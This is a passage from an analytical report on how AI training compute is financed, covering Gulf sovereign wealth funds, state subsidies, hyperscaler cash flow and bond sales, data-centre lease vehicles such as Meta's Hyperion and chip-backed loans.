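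Gulf funds at first invested faster than they had before the war, though many observers had expected them to retreat. In March, DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) reported that Gulf money might stay closer to home, and a Gulf official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni that governments were already reviewing how to use their funds. But the five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, according to Fortune (2026), a faster pace than their average over the five years before the war. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) put investment in the first half at $53.9 billion, the highest ever. In October, Warner and Martin's *Qatar's wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue* (2026) reported that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) was also still spending.

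Martin (2026), in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, gives a forecast of $136 billion in investment for 2026. To reach it, the funds would have to invest $82 billion in the second half, about 50% more than in their record first half.

Spending probably held up because funds like Mubadala pay for new investments by selling old ones, and because large deals take months to complete. Governments can also borrow instead of drawing on their funds. Fitch Ratings (2026) expects Kuwait's government debt to rise from 2.9% of GDP in the 2024 financial year to 38% by the end of the 2028 financial year, while most of the country's foreign assets stay in its Future Generations Fund. A long war would gradually weaken this protection, because lost oil income would leave the funds smaller later.

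PIF has much less room to invest, and its difficulties began before the war. Callen estimates that it lost 4.4% on its assets in 2025. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Public Investment Fund Doubles Profit to SAR65 Billion* reports that government injections into the fund fell by more than 90% that year. *Saudi Arabia's $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* (2026) reports that PIF owed nearly $200 billion at the end of 2025, or 21% of its assets, compared with a typical 10–15% for large funds. PIF (2025) reported investing $171 billion in its priority sectors from 2021 to 2024, including $56.8 billion in 2024. PIF (2026) put the total at $199 billion by the end of 2025. If the two totals are comparable, investment in these sectors halved to about $28 billion in 2025.

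The war has made this worse. *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Yemen's Houthi forces hit PIF's headquarters twice in a week in November, and that the Saudi government expects a deficit of about $51 billion in 2027. PIF raised $7 billion from bonds in May and borrowed another $3 billion in the autumn. It could still make one large AI investment, but it would probably have to sell assets or borrow to do so.

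### What the funds have bought

The sums in this table are for whole funding rounds or projects unless it states otherwise. Funds rarely publish their own part.

| Investor | Date | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | October 2024, March 2026 | OpenAI's rounds of $6.6 billion and $122 billion |
| MGX | October 2025 | Aligned Data Centers, which the AI Infrastructure Partnership and others agreed to buy for about $40 billion |
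| MGX | February and May 2026 | Anthropic's rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion |
| QIA | September 2025, February 2026 | Anthropic's rounds of $13 billion and $30 billion |
| QIA | December 2025 | A planned $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with the investment firm Brookfield |
| PIF | February 2026 | $3 billion of its own money in xAI, through its AI company Humain |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | June 2025 | The AI Infrastructure Partnership |
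| GIC | September 2025, February 2026 | Anthropic's rounds of $13 billion and $30 billion |
| Temasek | 2025, February 2026 | The AI Infrastructure Partnership; Anthropic's $30 billion round |

Global SWF found that all state-owned investors together put $21 billion into AI in the six years to 2025, less than a third of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. Gulf News reports Global SWF's broader count, for AI and digitalisation, as $66 billion in 2025 alone, though this probably includes many investments that have little to do with training. Kuwait's fund has just over $1 trillion of assets, but The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors* puts its AI investments at about $3 billion over five years.

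Some announced deals move money between arms of the same state. On 1 November 2026 PIF sold 49% of Humain to Aramco, a company the Saudi state controls and PIF partly owns. *Saudi Arabia's $1trn wealth pot suffers an identity crisis* treats $2.6 billion as the price of the stake, whereas Hancock describes it as money that Aramco will put into Humain this year. Humain could buy chips with money from Aramco, but a payment to PIF would add nothing to Humain's budget.

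### Stargate UAE

State money can also pay for a particular site. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A week later, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre on the campus. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the first stage would cost about $7.6 billion, and the full gigawatt would cost about as much as Mubadala invested worldwide in 2025. The whole campus would cost $190 billion. OpenAI doesn't have to raise this money, but it can't use it elsewhere, as it could with the proceeds of a share sale. The location matters less for training than for serving customers, because a training run doesn't have to be close to users.

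The United States set two conditions. The UAE has to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it has at home, so the first gigawatt commits it to roughly $76 billion in the two countries combined. The UAE already had the money, but G42 also needs export licences for its chips. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting rules. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 70 megawatts, around a third of the first stage.

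The war added a physical risk to data centres in the Gulf, where Iranian drones damaged Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. An investor can keep shares in Anthropic during such a war, but a data centre in Abu Dhabi may need air defences, more expensive insurance and a tenant willing to depend on it.

### Conditions on both sides

A state that buys into an American developer may need clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that examines such purchases for security risks. A review takes up to 45 days and an investigation normally up to 45 more, after which the president has 15 days to decide. Small stakes without a board seat or access to sensitive technology often avoid this process, so it restricts foreign control of a developer more than it restricts the supply of money.

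Many Gulf governments want computing capacity in their own countries in return for their investment. Humain and xAI agreed on a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia three months before Humain invested $3 billion in xAI. War damage may mean that more of this money is needed at home. Robert Mogielnicki notes in AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* that L'imad, the Abu Dhabi fund that absorbed ADQ in 2026, plans to spend billions on ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, with $1.1 trillion, has almost no domestic assets and could not easily shift to investing at home.

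Developers can turn investors away too. In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in the company. A Mubadala company bought about $500 million of those shares. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek Gulf investment, even though this might enrich dictators, because staying at the frontier would be much harder without the money. QIA invested two months later and MGX the following February. Anthropic's need for capital outweighed its objection, but it has far more cash now and could be more selective.

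### Loans, grants and stakes from governments

A government can also finance AI directly, as China does through state funds and state banks. In May 2024 China set up the third phase of its national chip fund, the "Big Fund", with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Six state banks promised a third of this and told their shareholders that they expected to pay it within ten years. Much of the fund's capital was therefore promised but not yet available to spend.

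In January 2025 the Big Fund helped start a 60 billion yuan AI fund, and Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) of finance over five years. The bank's pledge averages about $27 billion a year for everything from chip factories to software, which is close to the upper estimate for Mubadala's AI investment alone. Chinese developers also have trouble buying compute even when they have the money, because US export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country since 2022.

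The US government has mostly supported industries that supply AI developers. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. That month OpenAI's finance chief suggested that federal guarantees could make borrowing for chips cheaper. The White House's AI adviser replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres.

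Japan has gone further, partly by financing projects in the United States. Its government agreed in a 2025 trade deal to have state lenders and insurers support $550 billion of US projects. The first list of projects, in February 2026, included a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio to supply AI data centres. At home, Japan plans more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by the 2030 financial year. The European Union announced €20 billion in February 2025 for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, but only adopted the legal change that allowed it to support them in January 2026.

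### Can a state move faster than markets?

A government that saw AI as a matter of national security might spend much more, and might accept losses that no investor would. But the money can take years to arrive, as the CHIPS and Science Act shows. Congress wanted more chip factories in the United States, partly because it feared depending on Taiwan. It authorised a subsidy programme in January 2021 but didn't provide the money, including $39 billion for manufacturing, until August 2022. Officials then had to write rules, invite applications and negotiate with each company. Intel agreed preliminary terms in March 2024 and final ones that November, and had received $2.2 billion by January 2025, about 29 months after the appropriation. By comparison, Anthropic took under six months to list and raise nearly $118 billion.

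In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already awarded but not paid. Intel received $5.7 billion within a week. Congress had appropriated the money three years earlier, and the government paid it much faster than before by skipping the remaining conditions.

A new appropriation can also be fast. Congress introduced and passed the CARES Act, its main response to the COVID-19 pandemic, in little more than a week in March 2020. One part provided $349 billion for small-business loans that the government would forgive if firms kept paying their staff. Banks began taking applications seven days after the president signed the law and had committed all the money by the twentieth day. This worked because nearly everyone in Congress agreed there was an emergency, banks already knew the borrowers, and the rules were simple.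 The program also led to tens of billions of dollars of suspected fraud.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a guarantee on the debt behind data-centre leases. Under US budget rules, Congress has to set aside only the expected loss:

appropriation = amount guaranteed × expected loss rate

At an assumed loss rate of 10%, $50 billion would cover the expected losses on $500 billion of guaranteed loans, enough to finance the $495 billion of assets needed for a tenfold rise in a $20 billion training budget. Private lenders would still supply the cash, probably sooner because they would no longer need to judge whether the developer could repay them. With an agreed emergency and a standard contract, a government could plausibly provide the guarantees as quickly as a company can list on the stock market, but otherwise the CHIPS Act is a better guide to the timing.

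States also have powers that investors lack. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can require companies to fill national defence orders before other orders. It could use this power to send chips to a favoured developer without waiting for new factories, but other customers would then receive theirs later.

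## Technology companies' cash flow and bonds

Hyperscalers can pay for AI faster than governments or outside investors can, because customers already pay them tens of billions of dollars every quarter for advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services. Once the board has approved a budget, managers can use this operating cash to order chips without negotiating with any investor. The board can also raise the budget partway through a year. Amazon, for example, planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 when it borrowed in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*), and had raised that to about $220 billion by the autumn.

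Alphabet's operations generated about $42 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026. That is slightly more than the $40 billion a year in extra rent needed to triple a $20 billion training budget, and eight months of cash at that rate would buy the $110 billion of machines being rented. Alphabet could in principle give its subsidiary Google DeepMind a far larger training budget without any outside investor's agreement, but it already spends more than its operations generate.

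### When spending overtook cash

Three of the five largest spenders had negative free cash flow in their latest quarters, which ended in August for Oracle and in September for the others.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $77.3 billion | −$34.9 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
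| Microsoft | $45.1 billion a year earlier | $45.2 billion | probably above zero |
| Meta | $30.0 billion a year earlier | about $36 billion | probably near zero |
| Oracle | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |

The Alphabet row comes from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). The figures for Amazon and Oracle come from Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026), and Microsoft's capital expenditure comes from *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), published by the Russian technology site ServerNews. Meta's capital expenditure is the four largest companies' combined $210 billion minus the amounts for the other three.

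Amazon's operating cash flow is the least certain number here, because it is identical to the free cash outflow for the twelve months to September given in 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Both could be right, but one may be a copying error. The free cash outflow is more likely to be correct, because 冀's *当科技巨头成为“影子银行* (2026) also takes it from Amazon's results.

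In 2024, the five biggest AI spenders used about half of their operating cash flow for capital expenditure. Over the last four quarters they used 95%, according to Furman (2026) in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*. In September, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projected in *Financing the AI Buildout* that 2026 would be the first year in which these companies' combined capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow. The quarterly figures suggest that it now does. Even if Microsoft's and Meta's operating cash flow had grown by a third in a year, the five companies' capital expenditure in their latest quarters would have exceeded their operating cash flow by about $30 billion.

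Furman also cites FactSet data showing that new borrowing paid for about a third of capital expenditure in the year to mid-2026, up from 9% in 2024. Companies' own cash was still nearly enough to cover their investment, but they borrowed because they also pay dividends, buy back shares, repay old debt and buy stakes in AI developers. Cutting buybacks is probably the fastest way to free more cash, since it needs nobody's consent. Alphabet has gone further and sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter, alongside $28.7 billion of bonds.

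The gap will probably widen. Rijo calculates that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan. If its operating cash flow stays the same, its free cash flow would fall to between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects free cash flow across the hyperscalers to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029.

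That recovery depends on investment growing more slowly. At the end of July, analysts expected the five companies' capital expenditure to be $777 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027, then to change little from 2028 to 2030, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, which uses data from the asset manager Vanguard. These forecasts don't include a multi-fold jump. If the five instead raised their spending by 70% in 2027, in line with recent growth, they would spend about $240 billion more than analysts expected that year, and the outflow Brill predicts could more than double.

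### How a company sells bonds

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower usually pays a fixed rate of interest and returns the whole principal on a set date. A sale by a large company goes roughly like this:

1. **Rating.** Agencies such as S&P and Moody's study the company's accounts and grade its ability to repay. The better grades, BBB− and above on S&P's scale, count as investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds buy little else. A first rating takes weeks. A regular issuer already has one, and the agencies usually grade its new bonds on the day of the sale.
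2. **Registration.** A large listed company keeps a general registration with the SEC that covers future bonds, so it doesn't have to wait for a review.
3. **Announcement.** In the morning, the company's banks tell investors how many parts the sale has, each with its own repayment date. They suggest a credit spread for each part, which is the extra interest above a government bond of the same length.
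4. **Order book.** Over the next few hours, investors tell the banks how much they want to buy and the lowest spread they would accept.
5. **Pricing.** If orders far exceed the amount on offer, the banks reduce the spread, and some investors drop out. The company may also decide to sell more. By the end of the day it has fixed the amount and the interest rate, and the banks divide the bonds among the buyers.
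6. **Closing.** Investors pay, usually within a week.

A regular issuer can therefore have the cash about a week after deciding to borrow. Amazon filed plans on 7 July 2026 for an eight-part bond sale of at least $25 billion (Sunil, 2026, *Amazon to raise at least $25 billion for AI infrastructure*). Anthropic's February funding round, which brought in a similar sum, took about five weeks.

Companies tend to sell bonds just after they publish quarterly results, when investors have fresh accounts to study. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and another €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November, according to Moltzen. Meta sold bonds in this period even though S&P changed the outlook on its rating to negative on 30 October. S&P made the change, which means it might lower the rating, because it was unsure about Meta's capital expenditure and free cash flow.

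Microsoft agreed to pay 6.15% interest on bonds due in 2046, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. Borrowing the $110 billion behind a tripled training budget would cost $6.8 billion a year in interest at Microsoft's rate and $9.5 billion at Oracle's. The principal falls due after twenty years, by which time the company may have replaced the chips three or four times. Deferring the principal keeps the early payments low, but the company has to set money aside for new chips while it still owes the full price of the old ones.

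For now, technology companies need little of the new money they raise to repay old bonds. The 2027 repayments that Moltzen lists for Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet total about $15 billion, less than these companies can raise in a week.

### Bank credit lines and Amazon's $80 billion facility

A company that sells a bond receives all the money at once and pays interest on it from the first day, even if it has no use for the money yet. A bank credit line is more flexible. For a small fee, banks promise to lend up to a limit for a set period. The company can then borrow, repay and borrow again, paying interest only on the amount it currently owes. Amazon has two unsecured credit lines, one of $15 billion and one of $5 billion.

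Banks also make term loans, which a company draws once or in stages and then repays by a fixed date. In June 2026 Amazon agreed to a $17.5 billion term loan led by Citigroup. *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) put Amazon's total debt at more than $225 billion, 50% higher than a year earlier. *Amazon залучила понад $17 млрд кредиту для розвитку ШІ та хмарної інфраструктури* (Internetua, 2026) reports that Amazon could draw the money until the end of September and has up to three years to repay each part, with interest at 0.625 to 0.875 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans between financial firms.

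In October 2026, Amazon disclosed a financing facility of up to $80 billion. Amazon can choose whether to use it, as with an ordinary credit line, but the facility finances purchases of equipment from suppliers and gives the lenders a claim on some of what Amazon buys. According to the filing that ServerNews quotes, the amount can vary with the size and timing of Amazon's orders and with prices. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said the company was working with partners on ways to balance its cash flow while it expands faster.

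| Amazon's borrowing | Amount | When Amazon can get the money |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit lines | $20 billion | At any time until they expire |
| Bank term loan, June 2026 | $17.5 billion | In stages until the end of September 2026 |
| Bond sale, July 2026 | At least $25 billion | About a week after the sale |
| Supplier financing, October 2026 | Up to about $80 billion | From early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028 |

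So the largest of the four arrangements supplied no money in 2026. If Amazon drew the money evenly over the seven quarters in which it is available, it would get $11.4 billion a quarter, 15% of what Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. That would help Amazon keep up its current pace of buying, but it would not pay for a multi-fold jump.

### What the companies borrowed in 2026

Brill, who manages investment-grade bond portfolios at the asset manager Invesco, gives totals for four companies. Invesco may hold these bonds, so it has an interest in how investors see them.

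| Company | Bonds in US dollars, 2026 | Bonds in other currencies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | none listed |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none listed |

These add up to $229 billion. The five hyperscalers issued only $93 billion in all of 2025 and $20 billion in 2024, according to Chief Investment Officer, although those totals may leave out some bonds in other currencies.

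Brill's article, published on 30 November, names Microsoft as the only major hyperscaler that had issued no debt during the year. But Microsoft had announced a $25 billion bond sale due to close on 4 November, so Brill's figures probably stop in October. Adding the $50 billion and €15 billion from the busy eight days brings Brill's total to about $296 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies. The bottom of that range is almost exactly Brill's original total, so the two ends may differ only in whether they include those eight days.

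The US Federal Reserve counts a much wider group of borrowers. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that debt issuance related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* that such debt rose over the same period from under 6% to about 31% of investment-grade issuance by non-financial companies. The Fed estimates that $1.1 trillion of such public debt is outstanding. If the two totals use similar definitions, more than half of it is less than a year old.

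Other totals for 2026 are lower, mostly because they count different things:

| Total for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $368 billion | Bonds sold by cloud companies and data-centre developers up to late October |
| $599 billion | A market estimate of AI-related debt that appears to include lower-rated borrowers |
| Over $680 billion | The Fed's count of debt related to advanced computing, up to October |

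The figure of $368 billion in bonds comes from Bloomberg data. 董 reports in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* that it is more than six times the total a year earlier. EconoTimes describes the same sum as investment-grade bonds only, which would exclude lower-rated companies such as the neocloud CoreWeave.

The Fed's total includes bonds sold to the general public and those sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell securities to large institutions without registering them. It leaves out private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which a borrower negotiates directly with a few investors. The totals in the table overlap, so adding them would count Amazon's bonds three times, but none is wholly contained in the one below it.

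The 31% share also depends on which companies are counted. Chief Investment Officer puts the five hyperscalers at only 11% of US investment-grade issuance up to the end of July, but that figure excludes every other company building for AI and probably compares the five with all investment-grade borrowers, including banks.

### Debt compared with earnings

Lenders judge a company's debt against what it earns. A common measure is

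leverage = debt / EBITDA

where EBITDA means yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation is the yearly charge by which a company spreads the cost of its machines over their working lives, and amortisation does the same for assets such as patents. Brill calculates that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their EBITDA by $323 billion. Each extra dollar of yearly earnings therefore came with about $1.13 of extra debt. Many companies with investment-grade ratings owe two or three times their EBITDA, so this is modest.

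EBITDA overstates the financial strength of companies that buy a lot of chips, though, because it ignores the cost of replacing them. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. If the same share applied to the $777 billion expected for 2026 and the equipment lasted five years, replacing that one year's purchases would cost about $104 billion a year, almost a third of the earnings growth. The debt figure also omits guarantees and leases that have yet to start. The Fed estimates that these, together with purchase contracts, total more than $3 trillion.

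Brill cites a projection that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would multiply it by 2.2. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Broadcom and Nvidia together had more than $800 billion of debt in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If earnings at all seven grew as projected, they could borrow about $960 billion more by 2029 without raising their leverage. That would cover both the $200 billion outflow expected in 2027 and the $495 billion of assets behind a tenfold rise in one developer's $20 billion training budget. If earnings grew by 15% a year instead, they could borrow only about $415 billion more, which would not cover both. The projection assumes that customers, including AI developers, will pay for much more computing than they do now.

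### How the money reaches OpenAI and Anthropic

A hyperscaler can fund an outside developer by buying its shares. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and Google put $10 billion into Anthropic when it listed. The developer can spend this money on training at any cloud company, unless the agreement restricts its choice.

More often, the hyperscaler uses the money to buy machines and rents them out. Suppose Amazon raises $25 billion from bonds, spends it on data centres and charges a yearly rent of 36% of their cost, the illustrative ratio used earlier. A developer could then rent about $9 billion of computing a year without raising the $25 billion itself. If it used 40% to 56% of that computing for training, its annual training budget would grow by $3.6 billion to $5.0 billion.

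The developer also benefits indirectly from the hyperscaler's credit rating. Furman notes that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 15%, while Microsoft borrows for twenty years at about 6%. To cover the purchase price and interest on a machine that lasts five years, its owner must earn about 30% of the price each year at 15% interest, but 24% at 6%. A hyperscaler can therefore charge less than a neocloud and still make a profit, although it may prefer to keep the difference when computing capacity is scarce.

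Hyperscalers that invest in AI labs often want long spending commitments in return. Amazon reportedly invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and received a promise that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The promise helps Amazon justify building more data centres, but Amazon would still owe its bondholders the full amount if Anthropic stopped paying. They therefore lend at Amazon's interest rate and spend little time examining Anthropic's finances.

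Building a data centre takes much longer than raising cash through a bond sale. Until new data centres are ready, Alphabet has to divide its existing chips among Google DeepMind, Google's own products and cloud customers such as Anthropic, and it still has to decide who gets them first, however much it borrows.

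## Leases, special-purpose vehicles and private credit

A hyperscaler can avoid borrowing to build a data centre by renting one from a company that borrows instead. The landlord is usually a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one project. Its lenders expect to be repaid from the rent, so they care mostly about who the tenant is and how long it has promised to pay. Many of these lenders provide private credit, which means loans from funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites an OECD estimate that 34% of private credit financed AI investment in 2025, up from 9% in 2024.

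*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual arrangement. A group of investors puts equity into a special-purpose vehicle, which then borrows from a small number of lenders. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs long leases and may add guarantees. The hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of a large sum upfront, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

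### Who owns, lends and pays at Hyperion

In October 2025, Meta moved its Hyperion campus in Louisiana into a joint venture. According to Meta (2025), funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. They split about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportion, so Blue Owl's funds pay about $21.6 billion and Meta pays about $5.4 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion.

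Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its share of the development costs. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for a special-purpose vehicle, according to press reports gathered by invest24.pages.dev. The bond manager PIMCO and a few other investors bought the debt privately. The debt and equity together exceed Blue Owl's share of the costs by about $8 billion. Interest may explain most of the difference, because the vehicle owes it from the start but collects no rent until the buildings open. The bonds yielded 6.58% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*), so four years of interest on $27 billion would come to about $7 billion.

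Meta has leased the whole campus for four years from completion, with options to extend. Its announcement did not include the rent, but the debt payments suggest a rough figure. Repaying $27 billion at 6.58% over sixteen years takes about $2.8 billion a year. Four years of rent at that rate would total about $11 billion, so the first lease alone would cover much less than lenders are owed.

Meta covered the gap with a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if the campus is worth less than an agreed sum when Meta leaves. The guarantee covers the first sixteen years of operation. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts it at $28 billion, slightly more than the debt. Meta can leave after four years, but leaving could cost it almost as much as if it had borrowed the money itself. If it left then, when the agreed value was $24 billion, and the campus was worth $14 billion,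 it would owe the venture $10 billion. The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

Very little of this appears in Meta's accounts as debt. Under US rules, a company must include a vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it both controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and bears a large part of the gains or losses. Meta concluded that it does not meet this test, which is debatable because Meta manages the construction and will run the property. *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, singled out the treatment in Meta's annual report.

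Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee either, because it thinks a payment is unlikely. It will record a lease liability only when the buildings go into use, and that liability will cover only the first four years of rent unless Meta is reasonably certain to renew. At the estimated rent, a four-year liability would be about $9.5 billion, roughly a third of the vehicle's debt.

Keeping $27 billion of debt off its books costs Meta roughly $300 million a year in extra interest. The vehicle's bonds paid about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, while Meta's own longest bonds, sold that same month, paid about 1.1 points more.

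The deal also excludes chips, the most expensive part of the data centre. The $27 billion pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta plans more than two gigawatts at Hyperion, which would cost at least $76 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, so it still has to find about $50 billion for machines. Meta nevertheless seems satisfied with the model. In March 2026 it approved a plan to transfer another $1.48 billion of data-centre assets to an outside partner for joint development.

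### How much a vehicle can borrow

If lenders supply part of the cost of a project, its owners have to supply only the rest:

assets = equity / (1 − loan share)

A special-purpose vehicle with $10 billion of equity and 80% debt can pay for $50 billion of assets ($10 billion / 0.2). At 90% debt, it could pay for $100 billion. Press figures for Hyperion imply a debt share of about 92%.

At 80% debt, the $110 billion of assets needed to triple a $20 billion training budget would require $22 billion of equity. The $495 billion needed for a tenfold rise would require $99 billion, less than Anthropic raised in November 2026. But lenders would have to lend the other $396 billion to a single developer, more than half of all the debt tied to advanced computing that the Federal Reserve counted in the first ten months of 2026. High leverage also leaves owners with little protection if the assets lose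 value. A 20% fall eliminates their equity at 80% debt, and an 8% fall does so at 92%.

Lenders usually decide the loan share by working backwards from the rent:

loan = (rent after running costs / cover) × [1 − (1 + i)^−N] / i

i is the interest rate, and N is the number of years over which the rent repays the loan. The cover is a safety margin, so a cover of 1.3 means the rent is 30% higher than the loan payments. Suppose $50 billion of chips and buildings earn $13.2 billion a year after running costs, in line with the earlier rent formula for assets with a five-year life.

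| Lease and interest rate | Largest loan | Assets that $10 billion of equity supports |
|---|---|---|
| Five years at 8% | $40.5 billion (81%) | $53 billion |
| Five years at 12% | $36.6 billion (73%) | $37 billion |
| Three years at 8% | $26.2 billion (52%) | $21 billion |

Shortening the lease by two years reduces the amount a landlord can borrow against it more than raising the interest rate by half does. A landlord can therefore borrow much less when a developer rents compute for only a short time.

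A developer with weak credit can borrow on better terms if its tenant has strong credit. Suppose a small developer with no credit rating signs a fifteen-year lease with Microsoft. Its lenders take a claim on the lease, and Microsoft pays its rent into an account they control. If the developer goes bankrupt, the lenders can appoint another company to run the building and keep collecting the rent. They are in effect lending against Microsoft's promise to pay rent, so they can accept a lower interest rate and a smaller safety margin. But rent normally starts only when the building is ready, so the lenders still bear the risk of delays. They may ask for a fixed-price building contract, a cash reserve or a guarantee that somebody will finish the work.

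When the tenant's credit is weak too, a hyperscaler can guarantee the lease. In August 2025, the small cloud company Fluidstack leased data-centre space in New York State from TeraWulf, which until then had mainly mined Bitcoin. Google guaranteed about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and received the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. Two months later, a TeraWulf subsidiary borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Google spent no cash on the guarantee, but without it TeraWulf and Fluidstack would probably have struggled to borrow that much.

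### Loans secured on chips

Most long-term AI debt has so far paid for buildings, according to the Bank of England's July report. The report also cites a JP Morgan estimate that chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. Chips are harder to finance with long-term debt because insurers and pension funds like to lend for ten years or more, while a chip may earn good rent for only five.

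CoreWeave, a neocloud, helped to create the market for shorter loans secured on chips. It first signs a customer to a take-or-pay contract, usually for two to five years. It then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and own the chips. Lenders give the subsidiary a delayed-draw term loan, a fixed sum that it draws in stages as chips arrive, so CoreWeave avoids paying full interest on money it cannot use yet. The customer's payments cover running costs first and then interest and principal. CoreWeave can take what is left if the subsidiary has met the lenders' conditions.

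The loan shrinks throughout its life, unlike an ordinary bond, because the chips will be worth little at the end. The table shows a five-year loan of $8 billion at 10% interest, secured on $10 billion of chips. The subsidiary pays $2.1 billion a year.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value if it falls 20% a year | Chips' value if it falls 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.7 billion | $8.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
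| 2 | $5.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 | $3.7 billion | $5.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $3.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, lenders could recover their money by selling them whenever the customer stopped paying. At 35%, they would lose about $1 billion if the customer stopped paying after two years, not counting the costs of a sale. The Bank of England found mixed evidence on which case is more realistic. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, but faster new ones could make them obsolete. Weak demand for AI could also end a shortage and cause a customer to fail at the same time, and lenders would then have to sell the chips when few buyers wanted them.

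CoreWeave built this business on few customers. Microsoft supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024, and its two largest customers together supplied 77%. OpenAI then signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion during 2025, which made CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft but more dependent on OpenAI, which pays much of its bill with investors' money. CoreWeave also depreciates its chips over six years, longer than its customers have generally agreed to pay for them, so it needs further contracts for the same chips to earn the full profit it expects.

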